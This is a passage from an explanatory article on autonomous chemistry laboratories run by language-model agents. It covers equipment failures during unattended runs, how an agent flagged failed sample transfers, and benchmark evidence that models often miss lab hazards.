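A fair comparison would give the same requests to several systems running the same underlying model. AutoLabs' five requests are public, and the EOS team has shown that its agent can write protocols for another laboratory's equipment from a written description of the devices and tasks. Somebody could therefore describe Big Kahuna to EOS and compare it with AutoLabs without using a robot.

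### What breaks during unattended runs

Even a perfect procedure depends on the equipment. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new materials, runs overnight with nobody in the room. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or running out of a starting material can stop the work. When the robots can't recover by themselves, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from home.

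Software could help keep supplies from running out, because a procedure already contains the amounts, but no instruction file can prevent a rack from jamming. AutoLabs' calibration samples, for example, need almost 80 mL of methanol in total. A program could calculate such totals and instruct the operator to load enough before the run. One of PRISM's prompts has a similar requirement, calling for at least 10 percent extra of every chemical and for the arithmetic to be written out.

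Some failures don't stop the robot. In the Toronto study, two of the 28 samples gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers, in which the instrument may not have drawn up the liquid properly. It flagged a third sample as a poor draw. The instructions for these samples were no different from those for the others, and the agent found the problems only because it examined the measurements. At one point in the study, it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

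Failures were also easier to find than to repair. When the researcher later asked to requeue both samples, the software rejected one because somebody was operating the instrument directly, and the log contains no record of a further attempt at the other. The study ended without data for either sample.

AutoLabs doesn't examine results, so it would miss a dispensing fault. If Big Kahuna drew up too little liquid from one vial in the ester experiment before the analysis, the reading would be low, and a chemist might conclude that the reaction had worked badly. Repeating some samples and weighing vials after each transfer would help distinguish a dispensing fault from a poor reaction.

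A run can also finish without trouble and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2023, the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that its laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. Sisson reports that the laboratory now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, which gives people much more data to check.

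### Recognizing chemical hazards

Most of these protections are designed to keep the equipment working or the procedure correct, and don't determine whether an experiment is safe. Liu and colleagues say their own checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether the proposed chemistry is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, which would assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

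Results from LabSafety Bench suggest that language models are not yet a dependable substitute for a safety review. The benchmark, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, tests models on hazards in realistic laboratory situations. Hsu and colleagues cite its finding that even leading models failed to identify critical hazards more than 30 percent of the time. In an experiment with three hazards, a model with an independent 30 percent chance of missing each one would find all three only about a third of the time.

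That result is for older models, and those available in late 2026 may do considerably better. It is still relevant to AutoLabs, because GPT-4o and o3-mini are also old. The test differs from AutoLabs' task in an important way, because its questions are directly about hazards, while a chemist who asks AutoLabs for a procedure may never mention them.

A safety review would still be needed even if a program enforced the robot's limits. The imine experiment uses capped vials of hot ammonia, but the temperature is far below the robot's maximum of 180 °C, the vials are only half full, and nothing collides. A program that enforced all of Big Kahuna's limits would therefore accept the procedure without checking the pressure in the vials.
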